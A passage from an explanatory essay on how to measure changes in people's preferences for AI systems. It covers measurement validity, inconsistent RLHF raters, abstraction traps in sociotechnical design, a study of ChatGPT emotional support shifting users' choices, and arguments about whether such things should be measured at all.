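| Predictive | Do the people it flags also turn down a free sample of beef? |
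| Hypothesis | Does it support reasonable theories, such as that health warnings change minds? |
| Consequential | What happens when the supermarket acts on it? |

The last question matters because of feedback. If the supermarket hides beef from everyone it flags, they will probably buy less of it, and the measure will seem to have been right. Barrier-to-exit has a problem with discriminant validity because it rises with the number of ratings a person gives. Rystrøm also lists construct validity among its problems.

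#### Testing the ratings that train assistants

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues applied some of these tests to human ratings in two datasets. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) One person rated the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of two similar requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the first person had no real preference about the greeting, and that the second formed a judgement from the wording.

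These errors don't cancel out, because the less consistent half of the raters judged prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It is still unknown whether leaving them out would produce a better assistant. Someone whose views were changing would also look inconsistent, so a developer who dropped inconsistent raters might lose some of the people who were thinking hardest.

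Consistent raters can also measure the wrong thing. If a developer uses "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive and a rater always takes it to mean informative, repeating the question won't reveal the misunderstanding.

Cost is the usual reason for skipping all this, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers can repeat a small sample of questions instead of all of them. Defining the concept is also expensive, and *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help. One expert rated two definitions of "digital empathy" for clarity, giving 4 out of 5 to one that a model wrote from a single prompt and 2 to one adapted from published research. Another expert rated the same two kinds of definition for "hate-based rhetoric" and gave both 1. Because only one expert rated each concept, these results show only that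 AI drafts may be worth trying.

### Abstraction errors

Programmers manage complexity by abstraction: they treat part of a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore the rest. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) describe five traps this creates for people trying to build fair software. Rakova and Chowdhury drew on the paper. The traps apply just as well to software that models what people want.

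1. *Framing:* leaving out part of the system that affects the result. A court's risk score may treat two groups equally, but a judge can follow it for one group and ignore it for the other.
2. *Portability:* moving software to a setting it doesn't suit. Four weeks without a purchase may mean something for beef, but not for Christmas pudding.
3. *Formalism:* taking a formula for the full meaning of a social concept. Dismissing an employee can be legal or illegal depending on the reason, although the outcome is the same. Similarly, someone can acquire the same taste from a good teacher or from a manipulative app.
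4. *Ripple effects:* overlooking how people respond to the technology. If customers who stop buying beef receive vouchers for it, some will stop in order to get the vouchers.
5. *Solutionism:* forgetting that the best answer may involve no technology. Someone who is losing her faith may need a friend more than an accurate profile.

Selbst and colleagues advise designers to model at least one social element, such as an institution or a user's likely response. In the supermarket example, that might be the family the man cooks for. They accept that modeling everything would defeat the purpose of abstraction, so the list is more useful for finding what a model leaves out than for deciding when to stop adding to it.

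They also warn that people can make a problem look solved by redefining it. For example, a company might add a "not interested" button and announce that users now control their feeds.

### The call for a science of preference change

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) called for a new field, "Preference Science", to study how AI systems change what people want. They wanted it to draw on psychology, cognitive science, computer science, marketing, economics, philosophy and law.

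Their framework links preferences to behaviour, ability and surroundings. If a running track opens near someone's home, she may start running, get better at it and come to enjoy it, which makes her run more. They also wanted researchers to study second-order preferences and what they call preference-change preferences, which are preferences about how one's preferences form. For example, someone might want to learn to love jazz at concerts but not in a cult.

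Franklin and colleagues define a preference as any mental process, conscious or not, that makes a person like or dislike something. This definition helps researchers from different fields talk to each other, but it is so broad that it includes habits and passing emotions. Almost any psychological change could then count as a change of preference, so researchers would still have to specify which kind they meant.

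Parts of this programme now exist. Carroll and colleagues have modelled preferences that an AI system can influence, Kanwal and Tran have proposed limits on that influence, and philosophers and computer scientists collaborated on the kidney-allocation study. But these teams have mostly worked separately and used different definitions, so there is still little of the coordination that Franklin and colleagues wanted.

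They had also asked for experiments with preference as the main outcome. Shi, Fang and colleagues ran one with OpenAI, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human.

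| Topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---:|---:|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The shift towards AI in the personal and free-choice groups remained clear after the researchers adjusted for the groups' different starting levels. It is less clear what kind of change this was. In separate experiments by the same team, five minutes with a chatbot raised people's opinion of the emotional support AI can give, even if they had asked for a human. Some participants may therefore have learned something about AI without changing what they want from a confidant. An economist could also object that the researchers did not observe whom participants confided in afterwards, and a philosopher could object that they did not ask whether participants endorsed the change.

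### What to add to logs

Longitudinal studies follow the same people over time, so they can show what changed and in what order. With random assignment, they can also help show why. But they are slow, and people drop out. Shi and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 1,394 finished the four-week study and 981 were in the final analysis. If people who disliked confiding in a chatbot were more likely to quit, the results overstate its appeal.

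The study also intruded on participants' privacy, because the researchers used AI models to classify what participants had told ChatGPT about their problems and feelings. From this they learned that people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to choose AI afterwards. But people who were already coming to like AI may have confided in it more, and so received more validation.

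Interviews can show why people act as they do. An interviewer could find out that the man gave up beef because his daughter had become a vegetarian, or that a rater had misunderstood "helpful". Transgender Facebook users similarly explained in written answers why old photos mattered to them, which a log of deleted tags couldn't show. But interviews take time, so samples are usually small, and a detailed life story is hard to make anonymous. People in the middle of a painful change may refuse to take part or stop halfway, and being asked a question can change the answer someone gives.

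In participatory design, the people who will live with a system help to decide what it should do, so they can challenge the definition itself. The supermarket's customers might say they would rather it asked whether they have changed their minds than guessed. Participatory design takes repeated meetings, which favour people with free time, and participants may have to discuss private matters in front of strangers. If the critics leave early, the designers will hear mainly from enthusiasts. Selbst and colleagues add that designers can become "accidental kingmakers" by listening mostly to groups they already know.

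### Whether to measure at all

Some things may be better left unmeasured. Selbst and colleagues argue that "Code calcifies", meaning that building a model requires settling on one definition even while people still dispute it. They also doubt that anyone can measure human psychology conclusively, and think a poor approximation is as likely to do harm as good. For example, a score for someone's progress through a gender transition would treat one route as standard and could expose people who hadn't told anyone.

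The usual reply is that systems already embody definitions by default. A feed that halves the weight of a click every 90 days treats users as having changed their minds once their newer clicks outweigh the old ones. Perhaps nobody intended this as a definition, but it applies to every user. Refusing to define a change of mind leaves that rule in place, and users can't easily dispute a rule that nobody has written down. Jacobs and Wallach warn that when people confuse a concept with its measure, the assumptions behind the measure come to seem normal.

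This is a good argument for examining the definitions in existing systems, but a weaker one for building new measures. A video service doesn't need to estimate anyone's religious doubts and can choose not to. The measurement method allows that choice, since Jacobs and Wallach say people shouldn't use a measure if its consequences would compromise values they want to uphold. A system can also respond to some changes without measuring them, such as when someone in Dawe's position asks it to stop showing her pregnancy adverts.
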